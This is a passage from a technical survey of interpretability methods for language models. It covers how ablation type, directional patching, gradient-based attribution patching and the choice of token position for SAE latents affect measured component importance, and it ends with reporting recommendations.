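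Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much that number depends on the ablation method. The original test used mean ablation on the heads outside the circuit, with a separate mean for each token position. Ablating the connections outside the circuit instead, which matches how the circuit was defined, raised the median score well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating at every position also gave lower scores than ablating only outside the positions that the circuit specifies. Some combinations produced scores below 0%, meaning that the isolated circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

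Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. One likely reason is that a mean over a few prompts still resembles those prompts and pushes the model towards the names in them.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the intact model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the isolated circuit's is 2 and 1. Dividing the average preferences gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. The original researchers divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages. The scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still fail on many prompts.

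A test on Pythia-2.8B shows spoofing. The model had to say which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, the level of random guessing. Resample ablation left it at 0%, because every replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of "x" characters so far. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary. Earlier researchers had graded three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used resampling or an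 approximation of it, and none matched that circuit perfectly. All three found the circuit perfectly once they were graded against the resample-ablation version and two of them were adapted to test connections rather than whole components.

Ablation methods can give similar results when used to remove a circuit but different results when used to replace everything outside it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) used zero, mean and resample ablation to remove the components that support a prediction, and the results were within seven percentage points of each other. When it instead kept those components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values.

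The paper explains that replacing activations with zeros makes the circuit look better than it is, because this also removes components that oppose the prediction. For example, if the circuit raises the right answer's score by 2 and the rest of the network lowers it by 1.5, the intact network's score is 0.5. Zeroing the rest of the network raises the score to 2, even though the circuit has not changed.

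### When the methods agree

Several newer studies found that their conclusions did not depend on which replacement they used. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small was the most important group of components for recalling facts under both methods, though the effects differed in size.

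*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B selected for their importance to school maths problems. Replacing the heads' activations with zeros lowered performance on the problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3%. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero ablation with mean ablation on the 1% of units that responded most to grammatical errors in seven models, and correlated the drops in accuracy under the two methods. In five models the correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999, but the units' mean activations in those models were only about 0.0001 or smaller, so replacing an activation with its mean was practically the same as replacing it with zero. The agreement between the methods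 therefore adds almost no evidence. In GPT-2, where the means are often clearly different from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

A researcher who reports that zero and mean ablation agree should also report how far apart the two replacement values were, because agreement is informative when the mean is far from zero. Using this agreement to check a head like L12H3 would require such a mean.

### Does zero ablation answer a different question?

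Some researchers use zero ablation deliberately. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, writes a head's output as its average plus a variation around that average. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation removes both and so tests the effect of switching the head off completely. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head in this sense, and leaves resample and optimal ablation to future work.

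This is a reasonable defence if the purpose is to shrink a model. Someone who deletes a head to save computation also deletes its constant, and wants to know how much this harms the model. The defence is weaker for a claim about what the head does. In the earlier example, the head writes 4 ± 0.5 and the unit computes max(0, *x* − 3). Suppose instead that the head writes 0 ± 0.5 and the unit computes max(0, *x* + 1). The new network gives the same output as the original on every input, because the constant 4 has moved from the head into the unit. Zeroing the head lowers the unit's average output from 1 to 0 in the original version but leaves it at 1 in the new one. Mean ablation gives the same result in both versions, and so does resample ablation.

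So what counts as "completely switched off" depends on where training happened to store a constant. That location is specific to the particular set of weights. It matters for deleting parts of them, but we can infer little from it about how the head processes its input. Massive activations are an example of this in real models. Zeroing them ruins LLaMA-2-7B, but the model still works when a few fixed numbers replace them.

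*Thinking Sparks!* also justifies its choice by noting that mean ablation barely distinguished a set of reasoning heads from a set of heads in the base model. Removing either set lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. But a method that separates the two sets more clearly is not necessarily more accurate. The sets may differ mainly in the constant part of their outputs, or the variation in each may matter equally.

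Zero would be a neutral value in a network that had learned to treat it as neutral. Li and Janson point out that dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero, can train a network to do this. But dropout also tends to spread a network's work over many components, which makes each one look less important. Retraining a finished network with dropout would also produce a different network from the one under study.

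### Patching one direction can activate a dormant pathway

Researchers often replace only part of an activation, because a feature may correspond to a direction in the activation space rather than to a whole component. To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, they calculate

patched activation = *b* + (*p*ₐ − *p*_b)*v*,

where *a* and *b* are the activations on the two prompts, and *p*ₐ and *p*_b measure how far each extends along *v*. The rest of *b* stays as it was.

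This can give an activation a value that no real input produces. Suppose a component's activation has two numbers. The first records which of two names came first in the sentence, but it is causally disconnected, meaning that later layers ignore it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every real input but later layers would respond if it changed. Let *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−1, 0), and let *v* point diagonally between the two axes.

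| What the researcher copies from *a* into *b* | Result | Second number, read by later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The diagonal patch changes the model's output because the difference in the ignored number pushes the dormant number to 1. The direction therefore appears to carry the order of the names, but the effect disappears if we remove the ignored part of the direction or copy the whole activation.

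Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found this in GPT-2 small (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*). They used prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model choose the wrong name. They did this once inside the feed-forward block of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the average preference switched to the wrong name.

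| What they copied | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero and that therefore cannot influence the model by itself. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction carries the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues also plotted the feed-forward layer's output along the direction that later heads read. That output barely depended on name order in normal runs but shifted markedly after the patch.

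The most specific check is to remove the part of the direction that the output matrix discards and repeat the patch. This check will miss directions that pass through the matrix but have no effect on later layers. Copying the whole activation is easier, but a weak effect could also mean that two real contributions cancelled out. Plotting the patched values against those from ordinary inputs helps with both problems, because a dormant pathway should produce values outside the usual range.

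The effect occurs in more than one task. Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL swap one fact for another by patching a trained direction in a feed-forward layer, although patching the layer's whole activation had a negligible effect. They also found an effective direction in the IOI task after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers. A successful patch along a trained direction is therefore weak evidence that the layer had learned to use that direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because information from earlier layers cannot bypass a patch there.

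## Checking gradient attributions where activations saturate

In large models, researchers often estimate the effect of a replacement from gradients instead of making the replacement. This method, attribution patching, is inaccurate where the network's response is nonlinear between the original value and the replacement. A researcher can then miss an important component or overrate a minor one.

The estimate is the change in a component's activation, from *a* on the original prompt to *a*′ on a second one, times the slope of the metric *L* at *a*.

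Patching each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B on 100 pairs of prompts takes 102,400 patched runs, while attribution patching takes three passes per pair, or 300 in total.

### How a flat region hides a component

Suppose a head can attend only to the BOS token or to a name, and *d* is the BOS token's score minus the name's. Softmax then gives the BOS token a weight of *w* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), which has a slope of *w*(1 − *w*). When *d* is 5, the weight is 0.9933 and the slope is only 0.0066. The table compares the real change in weight with the straight-line estimate.

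| Score difference | Real change in weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 → 4 | −0.011 | −0.007 |
| 5 → −5 | −0.987 | −0.066 |
| 0 → −1 | −0.231 | −0.25 |
| 0 → −10 | −0.500 | −2.5 |

In the second row, the patch moves nearly all the head's attention from the BOS token to the name, but the estimate is about fifteen times too small. A component that causes this switch would rank far too low. Heads with an attention sink at position 0 are especially prone to this error because their attention is already nearly saturated.

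The last row has the opposite error. The slope is steep at 0, but the function soon flattens out, so the estimate is five times too large and implies an impossible weight of −2. Steps this long are more likely when replacement values are far from the original.

Saturated attention can make a gradient attribution miss much of a patch's effect only if the patch changes the attention scores by a large amount. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score changes by about log(1/α), which is 5 for the name's initial weight of 0.0067. When the paper's experiments held the attention weights fixed, patching a whole state still had 90% of its effect, so saturated attention could have hidden little of that effect.

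### The two corrections in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues developed a corrected version of attribution patching, AtP*. Its first correction concerns queries and keys, the vectors a head multiplies together to get its attention scores. AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and extrapolates only from there:

estimate = Σⱼ (new *A*ⱼ − old *A*ⱼ) · ∂*L*/∂*A*ⱼ,

where *A*ⱼ is the weight on position *j*. In the example, it would use the real change of −0.987. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. The estimate still treats everything after the attention weights as a straight line.

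The second correction, GradDrop, deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 24-layer model, blocking the later layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 22 passes gives 0.01. The result is 1.22/23, or about 0.05. This is about half the true effect but five times the original estimate, so the component moves up the ranking.

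Kramár and colleagues tested the corrections on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. On a prompt asking for a city's country, the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components in the largest model. GradDrop recovered the worst misses among neurons, three of which the paper highlights. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with a direct effect. Cancellation would produce such high ratios. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

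Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. The methods were also judged by ranking, so the tests do not show how close the estimated sizes are to the real ones.

### How large the errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the sizes of gradient attributions with the effects measured by direct patching. The table gives the median relative error for several kinds of component, before and after the paper's own correction.

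| Component | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% → 1.1% | 5.1% → 1.3% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% → 4.0% | not reported |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% → 11.7% | 32.8% → 12.1% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% → 13.6% | 42.1% → 14.2% |

A researcher can therefore avoid much of the error for neurons by measuring them after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues did. The high error for the residual stream also fits their expectation that larger components would respond less linearly.

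The correction adds a term for curvature, ½*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, where *δ* is the change in activation and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. In the saturated example, this changes the estimate from −0.066 to −0.39, still less than half the real effect. Attribution patching also underestimated the effect of a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small that detects repeated names in the IOI task. The real effect was 0.765, which ranked the head seventh, but the estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

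The curvature term can also overshoot. On the same task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the five most important components from 22.3% to 47.5%. Dividing the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18.0%.

Zhang and Wang treat a large ratio of the curvature term to the original estimate as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The warning fails in the last row of the softmax table. The function has no curvature at 0, so the ratio is zero even though the estimate is five times too large.

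They trace most of the error to the network's later response rather than the component's own activation function, and argue that local fixes such as AtP* are therefore incomplete. For neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. But they left AtP* out of their accuracy comparison because it divides the network into different components, so it is still unclear how much error remains after AtP* recomputes the softmax.

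### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with an average along a path from *a* to *a*′:

estimate = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∫₀¹ (∂*L*/∂*a* at *a* + *t*(*a*′ − *a*)) d*t*.

For one component with everything else held fixed, this integral equals the exact effect of the patch. A few points can be enough to estimate it. When the score difference goes from 5 to −5, the slopes at 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 average 0.0991. Multiplying this average by the change of −10 gives −0.991, very close to the actual effect of −0.987.

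The drawback is that each component needs its own series of gradients, which takes more compute than patching it. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. In their tests of Pythia-410M on IOI, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. More steps should bring the average closer to the direct patch, so the remaining error probably has another source.

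EAP-IG, a version that needs less compute, scores all the connections between components at once. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that the method averages the gradients along a line between the two prompts' input embeddings. Every activation in the network then changes along the line, so the guarantee for a single component no longer applies. The points on the line are also unusual inputs, because the midpoint between the embeddings of "Mary" and "John" is generally not the embedding of any word.

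For images, the path usually starts from a black image, which raises the same concerns as a black mask. A pixel that is already black gets a score of zero because it does not change along the path, even if it is part of a black dog. The pixel scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the two images, but the method may still divide that total incorrectly among the pixels.

Kim and colleagues argue that the straight path picks up noise because it introduces fine texture as fast as overall shape, so they use a path that introduces the dominant structure first. They acknowledge that neither path guarantees faithful scores. *EAP-GP* (2025) adjusts the path for language models to avoid flat regions. Its performance fell when it used more than five steps, possibly because the gradients became unstable near the second prompt.

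### Gradient scores on the MIB benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods by the circuits they find. It built circuits of different sizes from the highest-scoring connections and replaced everything else with activations from a second prompt. It then averaged how far the circuits were from fully recovering the model's preference for the right answer, so 0 is the best score.

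They also trained a model with a known circuit. The last column measures how well each method ranks that circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method for scoring connections | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
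| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The gradient methods approximate direct patching, yet direct patching itself does badly everywhere except in GPT-2 small, where it does best. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer examples for it because it is slow, and the effect of patching one connection may not predict the effect of patching many together. A good MIB score therefore shows that a method selects a useful set of connections, but not that its scores for individual connections are accurate.

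Accuracy can also vary widely between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with direct patching in two models that control robots. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which was not significantly different from zero.

### Checking a set of scores

A researcher should therefore check gradient scores on the model and task under study. Directly patching the highest-scoring components shows which scores are exaggerated, and patching a random sample of the rest can reveal components whose scores are too low.

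Suppose a researcher scores 1,024 heads and counts an effect of at least 0.1 as important. The direct patches give these results:

| Group | Heads | Patched directly | Important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| The rest | 974 | 96 | 3 |

Eight of the top 50 heads were false alarms. Three of the 96 heads sampled from the other 974 were misses, which suggests about 30 misses among all 974, so the original list may contain only 42 of some 72 important heads. Because the sample contained so few misses, the 95% range for the total number of misses is wide, from about 6 to 86. The researcher should report these counts along with the typical error and the correlation between estimated and direct effects, separately for each group. Correlation alone is not enough, because it would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too small.

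The random sample is necessary because the top components can have different errors from the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tried shifting all the untested estimates by the median error of the top-scoring components. This increased the average error in eight of nine settings. A sample spread across high and low scores gave a better correction. In Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to test more top-scoring components.

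To draw such a sample, they sorted the components by the size of their scores, divided them into eight equal groups and took the same number from each. Samples of 32 or 64 worked better than 16, but 128 was not consistently better still. Samples of 32 or 64 are enough to estimate a typical error, but finding rare misses takes more. If a researcher patches 100 low-scoring components and finds no misses, as many as 3% of the group could still be misses at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be 300 in a group of 10,000 neurons.

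The number of direct patches needed also depends on the task. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues had to patch only 32 top-scoring neurons per layer to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect on subject–verb agreement. They needed 2,416 for IOI and 5,664 for recalling facts.

When there are too many components to sample well, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the low-scoring ones. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that include it with the average effect of the groups that don't, and calculate an upper limit on its possible effect. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong redundancy between components can make the limit too low.

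Direct patching confirms the size of an effect but not its source. If a filter responds to padding, or a head responds to position 0, patching can confirm its score even though the score is a boundary artefact.

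## Choosing and reporting the token positions measured

An SAE latent is active at many tokens, and ablating it has a different effect at each one. To give the latent a single score, a researcher has to choose where to measure, and usually chooses the token where the latent is most active. That token depends on the SAE as well as on the language model, so the same latent can get different scores in two SAEs just because the researcher measured it at different tokens.

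### How the SAE determines the position

To ablate a latent at position *t*, the researcher subtracts its contribution from the residual stream:

altered *h*ₜ = *h*ₜ − *a*ₜ*d*,

where *h*ₜ is the residual-stream vector, *a*ₜ is the latent's activation and *d* is the direction the SAE has learned for it. A common measure of the effect is KL divergence, which grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from their original values.

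The language model produces *h*ₜ, but the SAE calculates *a*ₜ. Suppose that two SAEs have learned nearly the same direction for a latent that responds to words about money:

| Token | Activation in SAE A | Activation in SAE B | Effect of ablation in either SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | 5.1 | 4.9 | about 0.1 |
| "loan" | 5.0 | 5.0 | about 0.4 |

The latent activates most strongly at "bank" in SAE A and at "loan" in SAE B. If we measure its effect at each SAE's peak token, it seems to matter four times as much in B, although the two SAEs give about the same effect when we compare them at the same token.

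In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) tested how often this happens. For each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Gemma-3-1B, Noël trained six SAEs from the same random starting weights. One was standard, two kept their directions close to the starting ones, and the other three each changed one setting: a lower learning rate, half as many active latents per token, or a different order of training texts. The shared start was meant to keep each latent the same across all six. Noël cites earlier work in which SAEs from different starts shared only about 30% of their latents.

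On 384 sequences of text, two SAEs had the same peak token for 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Picking at random from the tokens where each latent fires would have given 3.5% in Gemma-2-2B, so the SAEs agreed more often than chance but still disagreed about most latents. Agreement in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536, because more text adds more tokens that could be the peak.

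Noël also compared six SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, after matching their latents by direction. Pairs of SAEs had the same peak token for 30% to 48% of matched latents. Even among latents with almost identical directions, agreement reached only about 60%.

Some of this disagreement may be real. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) shows that two latents can have identical directions yet never fire on the same input. Latents that start with the same direction may not match after training either. In Noël's standard SAE, the median cosine similarity between a latent's starting and final directions was only 0.231, so some latents may have ended up with different functions in different SAEs.

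### How much disagreement comes from the positions

To measure the cost of mismatched positions, Noël split the variation in ablation effects into four parts:

- **Latent:** some latents have larger effects than others in every SAE.
- **SAE:** some SAEs give larger effects for every latent.
- **Latent-by-SAE:** a latent has a larger or smaller effect in one SAE than the two averages predict.
- **Position:** the same latent in the same SAE has different effects at different tokens.

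Measuring a latent at different token positions in different SAEs can produce the latent-by-SAE part, which someone comparing SAEs would interpret as disagreement about which latents matter. Suppose that in both SAEs, latent P has an effect of 2 at one token and 6 at another, and latent Q always has an effect of 8. If P peaks at the first of these tokens in SAE A and at the second in SAE B, measuring it at its peak gives an effect of 2 in A and 6 in B.

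| | SAE A | SAE B | Latent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent P | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Latent Q | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| SAE's average | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Based on the averages, P's expected effect in SAE A is 4 + 5 − 6 = 3. The measured effect is 2, and each of the other three measurements also differs from its expected value by 1. The squared distances of the four measurements from the overall average of 6 sum to 24, of which 16 comes from the latents, 4 from the SAEs and 4 (17%) from the latent-by-SAE part. If the researcher measures P at its second token in both SAEs, P's effect is 6 in each and the latent-by-SAE share falls to zero.

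Noël made the same comparison on real latents, using up to six positions per latent. The shared positions came from tokens where the latent fires in all six SAEs, with priority given to those where the lowest of the six activations was high.

| Model | Latents compared | Latent-by-SAE share, each SAE's own positions | Latent-by-SAE share, shared positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
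| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The 0.0% means that the share was too small to detect, since the method sets negative estimates to zero.

Preferring tokens where all six activations are high could favour tokens on which the SAEs already agree, so Noël tried a second rule. It began with every SAE's own peak tokens, kept those where the latent fires in all six, and ranked them by average activation. The share was again 0.0% in Gemma-2-2B, but 6.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Part of the improvement in Gemma-3-1B therefore depends on how the researcher picks the shared positions.

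Noël also estimated how well a ranking of latents by importance would hold up with other SAEs:

reliability = *L* / (*L* + *I* + *R*/*n*),

where *L* is the variance between latents, *I* is the latent-by-SAE variance, *R* is the remaining variance and *n* is the number of SAEs. Under the first rule, shared positions raised reliability from 0.738 to 0.869 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.634 to 0.767 in Gemma-3-1B. As Noël points out, this is not separate evidence, because a smaller *I* raises the result automatically.

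### Most of the variation is not an edge effect

Position was the largest of the four parts of the variation. In Gemma-2-2B, differences between tokens for the same latent in the same SAE accounted for 67.4% of it. This figure is approximate because it comes from the smallest set of texts and each SAE was measured at its own positions.

If the start of the text caused most of these differences, a token's place in the text should help predict the effect. Noël tried to predict the effect from the token's relative position in the text, the size of the activation, and how that activation ranked among the latent's measured positions. Together these explained only 0.5% of the variation within latents. In a separate test on 2,700 latents, the rank correlation between position and effect was −0.087, so effects were only slightly larger near the start.

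Most of the variation is therefore not a boundary artefact. A latent's effect may instead depend on context. For example, ablating the money latent might change little where the rest of the sentence already makes the next word obvious. Noël did not find out what distinguishes the tokens with large effects.

The position-by-position plot recommended for attention heads is also worth making for latents. A regression on relative position could miss a spike confined to the first one or two tokens if few measurements were taken there.

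### What position 0 does to explained variance

Noël's evidence about position 0 concerns how well an SAE rebuilds the model's activations, and is separate from the results on ablation. The usual measure is

explained variance = 1 − Σ|*x* − *x̂*|² / Σ|*x* − *x̄*|²,

where *x* is an activation vector, *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of it and *x̄* is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1. One that outputs the average every time scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

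For one Gemma Scope SAE, Noël found an explained variance of 0.863 without position 0 and −3.5 with it. A text of 100 tokens shows how a single vector can do this:

| | Squared distance from the average | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 99 ordinary positions, total | 990 | 99 |
| Position 0 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| All positions | 10,990 | 40,099 |

Explained variance is 1 − 99/990 = 0.9 without position 0 and 1 − 40,099/10,990 ≈ −2.65 with it, ignoring the small shift in the average. The score falls well below zero only if the reconstruction at position 0 is further from the real vector than the average is. If the SAE had output the average there, the error at that position would be 10,000 and the score would be 0.08, even though the vector is very large.

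Gemma Scope SAEs do badly at position 0 because they were never trained on it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that they left BOS tokens out of both training and evaluation. Noël's −3.5 therefore shows that a researcher who replaces a model's activations with this SAE's reconstructions should keep the original vector at position 0, but it does not show that the SAE is poor on ordinary text.

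Delisle and Tan (2026) got similar results in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* when they trained SAEs without the extreme vectors that produce attention sinks. In Gemma-2-2B, explained variance was 0.83 on ordinary tokens and −5.44 on all tokens. In GPT-2, the figures were 0.91 and −2.53.

The opposite error occurs when an SAE reconstructs the huge vector well. If the error at position 0 in the example were only 10, and the SAE left half the variance at ordinary positions unexplained, the total score would still be 0.95. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall, but only 67% of the variance outside the direction along which activations vary most.

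### Huge vectors also distort ablation rankings

An SAE may use several latents to reconstruct one huge vector. For example, it could reconstruct (100, 0) as (50, 3) + (50, −3). Ablating the first latent removes half the large value and also leaves the second latent's −3 uncancelled. In the four models Delisle and Tan tested, removing only the part of a latent's contribution outside the dominant direction caused at least 88% of the damage. Such a latent ranks high because of how the SAE happened to divide up one vector.

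Another SAE may divide the dominant direction differently. In GPT-2, only about 3 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had a close match in an SAE trained from another random start, compared with about 23 of 50 random latents. After Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose directions partly aligned with the dominant one, 77.5% of the new top 50 had a match.

Leaving out the first position solves this problem in some models only. The table shows how much of the variance lies along the dominant direction:

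| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In Pythia and Qwen, extreme vectors must also occur elsewhere in the text. The Gemma figure falls mainly when the special tokens are excluded too, possibly because some software pads short texts on the left, which moves the BOS token away from index 0. Researchers should therefore look for the first real token instead of assuming it is at index 0.

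Excluding vectors by length is another option. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, and each removed the same activations, about 0.8% of the total. In a late layer, the highest cutoff removed none, so more than one cutoff is worth trying.

The tokens just after BOS can also differ from later ones. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAE reconstruction error in Gemma 2 9B was close to zero at the first few ordinary tokens and then rose quickly. An SAE may therefore score better on short texts than on long ones.

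### Dividing by the size of the ablation

Ablating a strongly active latent removes a longer vector than ablating a weakly active one. Noël shows that adjusting for this can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared 40 of the latents that fire most rarely in a trained SAE with 35 that fire about as rarely in an untrained, random one, calculated the ratio of the trained latent's effect to the random latent's for every trained-random pair, and took the median.

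| Measure | Median ratio, trained to random | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
| KL divergence divided by the length of the removed vector | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

The trained latents matter less than the random ones when measured by total effect, but more when measured by effect per unit of length removed. Suppose that ablating a trained latent removes a vector of length 4 and has an effect of 0.08, while ablating a random latent removes a vector of length 20 and has an effect of 0.2. The trained latent then has 0.4 times the effect of the random one, but twice the effect per unit of length (0.02 versus 0.01).

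The undivided effect measures how much the model's output depends on what the latent normally adds, while the divided effect measures how strongly the output responds to a given amount of change in the latent's direction. Noël recommends reporting the divided effect, but the undivided effect is the right one for a claim about the latent's contribution in normal use, because a latent that usually adds a long vector does contribute more.

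Dividing the effect by the vector's length may not fully remove the influence of size. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so doubling the vector's length roughly quadruples the effect and doubles the effect per unit of length. Using perturbations of equal size, a form of matched control, avoids this problem.

### Measuring at a fixed position or at every position

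Measuring every latent at one fixed position, such as the last token of the prompt, prevents the SAE from influencing the choice of position, but it misses latents that act at earlier positions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports 548 non-negligible effects from single-latent ablations. Of these, 213 came from latents that never fire at the final position, the only one the study's probe reads.

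Position also matters when researchers select latents. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compared selecting a latent at the target word with selecting it just before that word. Selecting it earlier made detection worse in all ten models tested, while using several latents instead of one made only a modest difference.

Averaging over every token where a latent fires reduces the influence of any single peak. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* for all latents that fired at five or more positions. They state which positions they averaged over. Noël, who audited their paper and four others, therefore goes too far in concluding that none of the five reported the position of its measurements.

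An average over the tokens where a latent fires still depends on the SAE, because the SAE determines which tokens those are. If ablating a latent has an effect of 0.4 at each of two tokens, the average is 0.4. If another SAE's version of the latent also fires weakly at eight more tokens, with an effect of 0.02 at each, the average falls to about 0.1.

Researchers can also measure an ablation's effect at a different token from the one they ablate. Noël mostly used the same token for both. Three tokens later, the effect was 38% of its original size for latents in layer 5 but 2% for those in layer 24. Measuring only at the ablated token can therefore miss much of an early latent's effect, so it may be worth summing the effect over the sequence, as in the comparisons with matched controls.

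### Limits of the evidence

Noël's results come from two Gemma models, so other model families may behave differently. The six SAEs for each model were trained on 12 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope. The Gemma Scope comparison confirms that fully trained SAEs have different peak tokens, but it cannot show that shared positions would remove the latent-by-SAE variation, because the Gemma Scope SAEs did not start from the same weights.

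Only 55% of the latents tested in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B fired at a common position in all six SAEs. Noël excluded the others, which were less consistent. Before the exclusion, the latent-by-SAE share was 18.4% in Gemma-2-2B and 24.8% in Gemma-3-1B, so the results for the retained latents probably understate the problem. Those results also don't show how to compare a latent across SAEs when it has no shared position.

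Results can also depend on the amount of text. Noël reports that several explanations that looked significant on 96 sequences failed on 384. The benefit of shared positions appeared at all three sample sizes, up to 1,536 sequences, but a result from a single set of texts should count as provisional.

### What to report

A researcher who publishes an ablation effect for a latent should state:

1. The rule for choosing positions, the number of positions per latent, and the amount of text searched. To compare SAEs, the researcher should use shared positions and say how many latents have none.
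2. Where the ablation took place and where the researcher measured its effect.
3. The spread of effects across positions as well as the average or median.
4. The effect both before and after dividing by the length of the removed vector, with the question each version answers.
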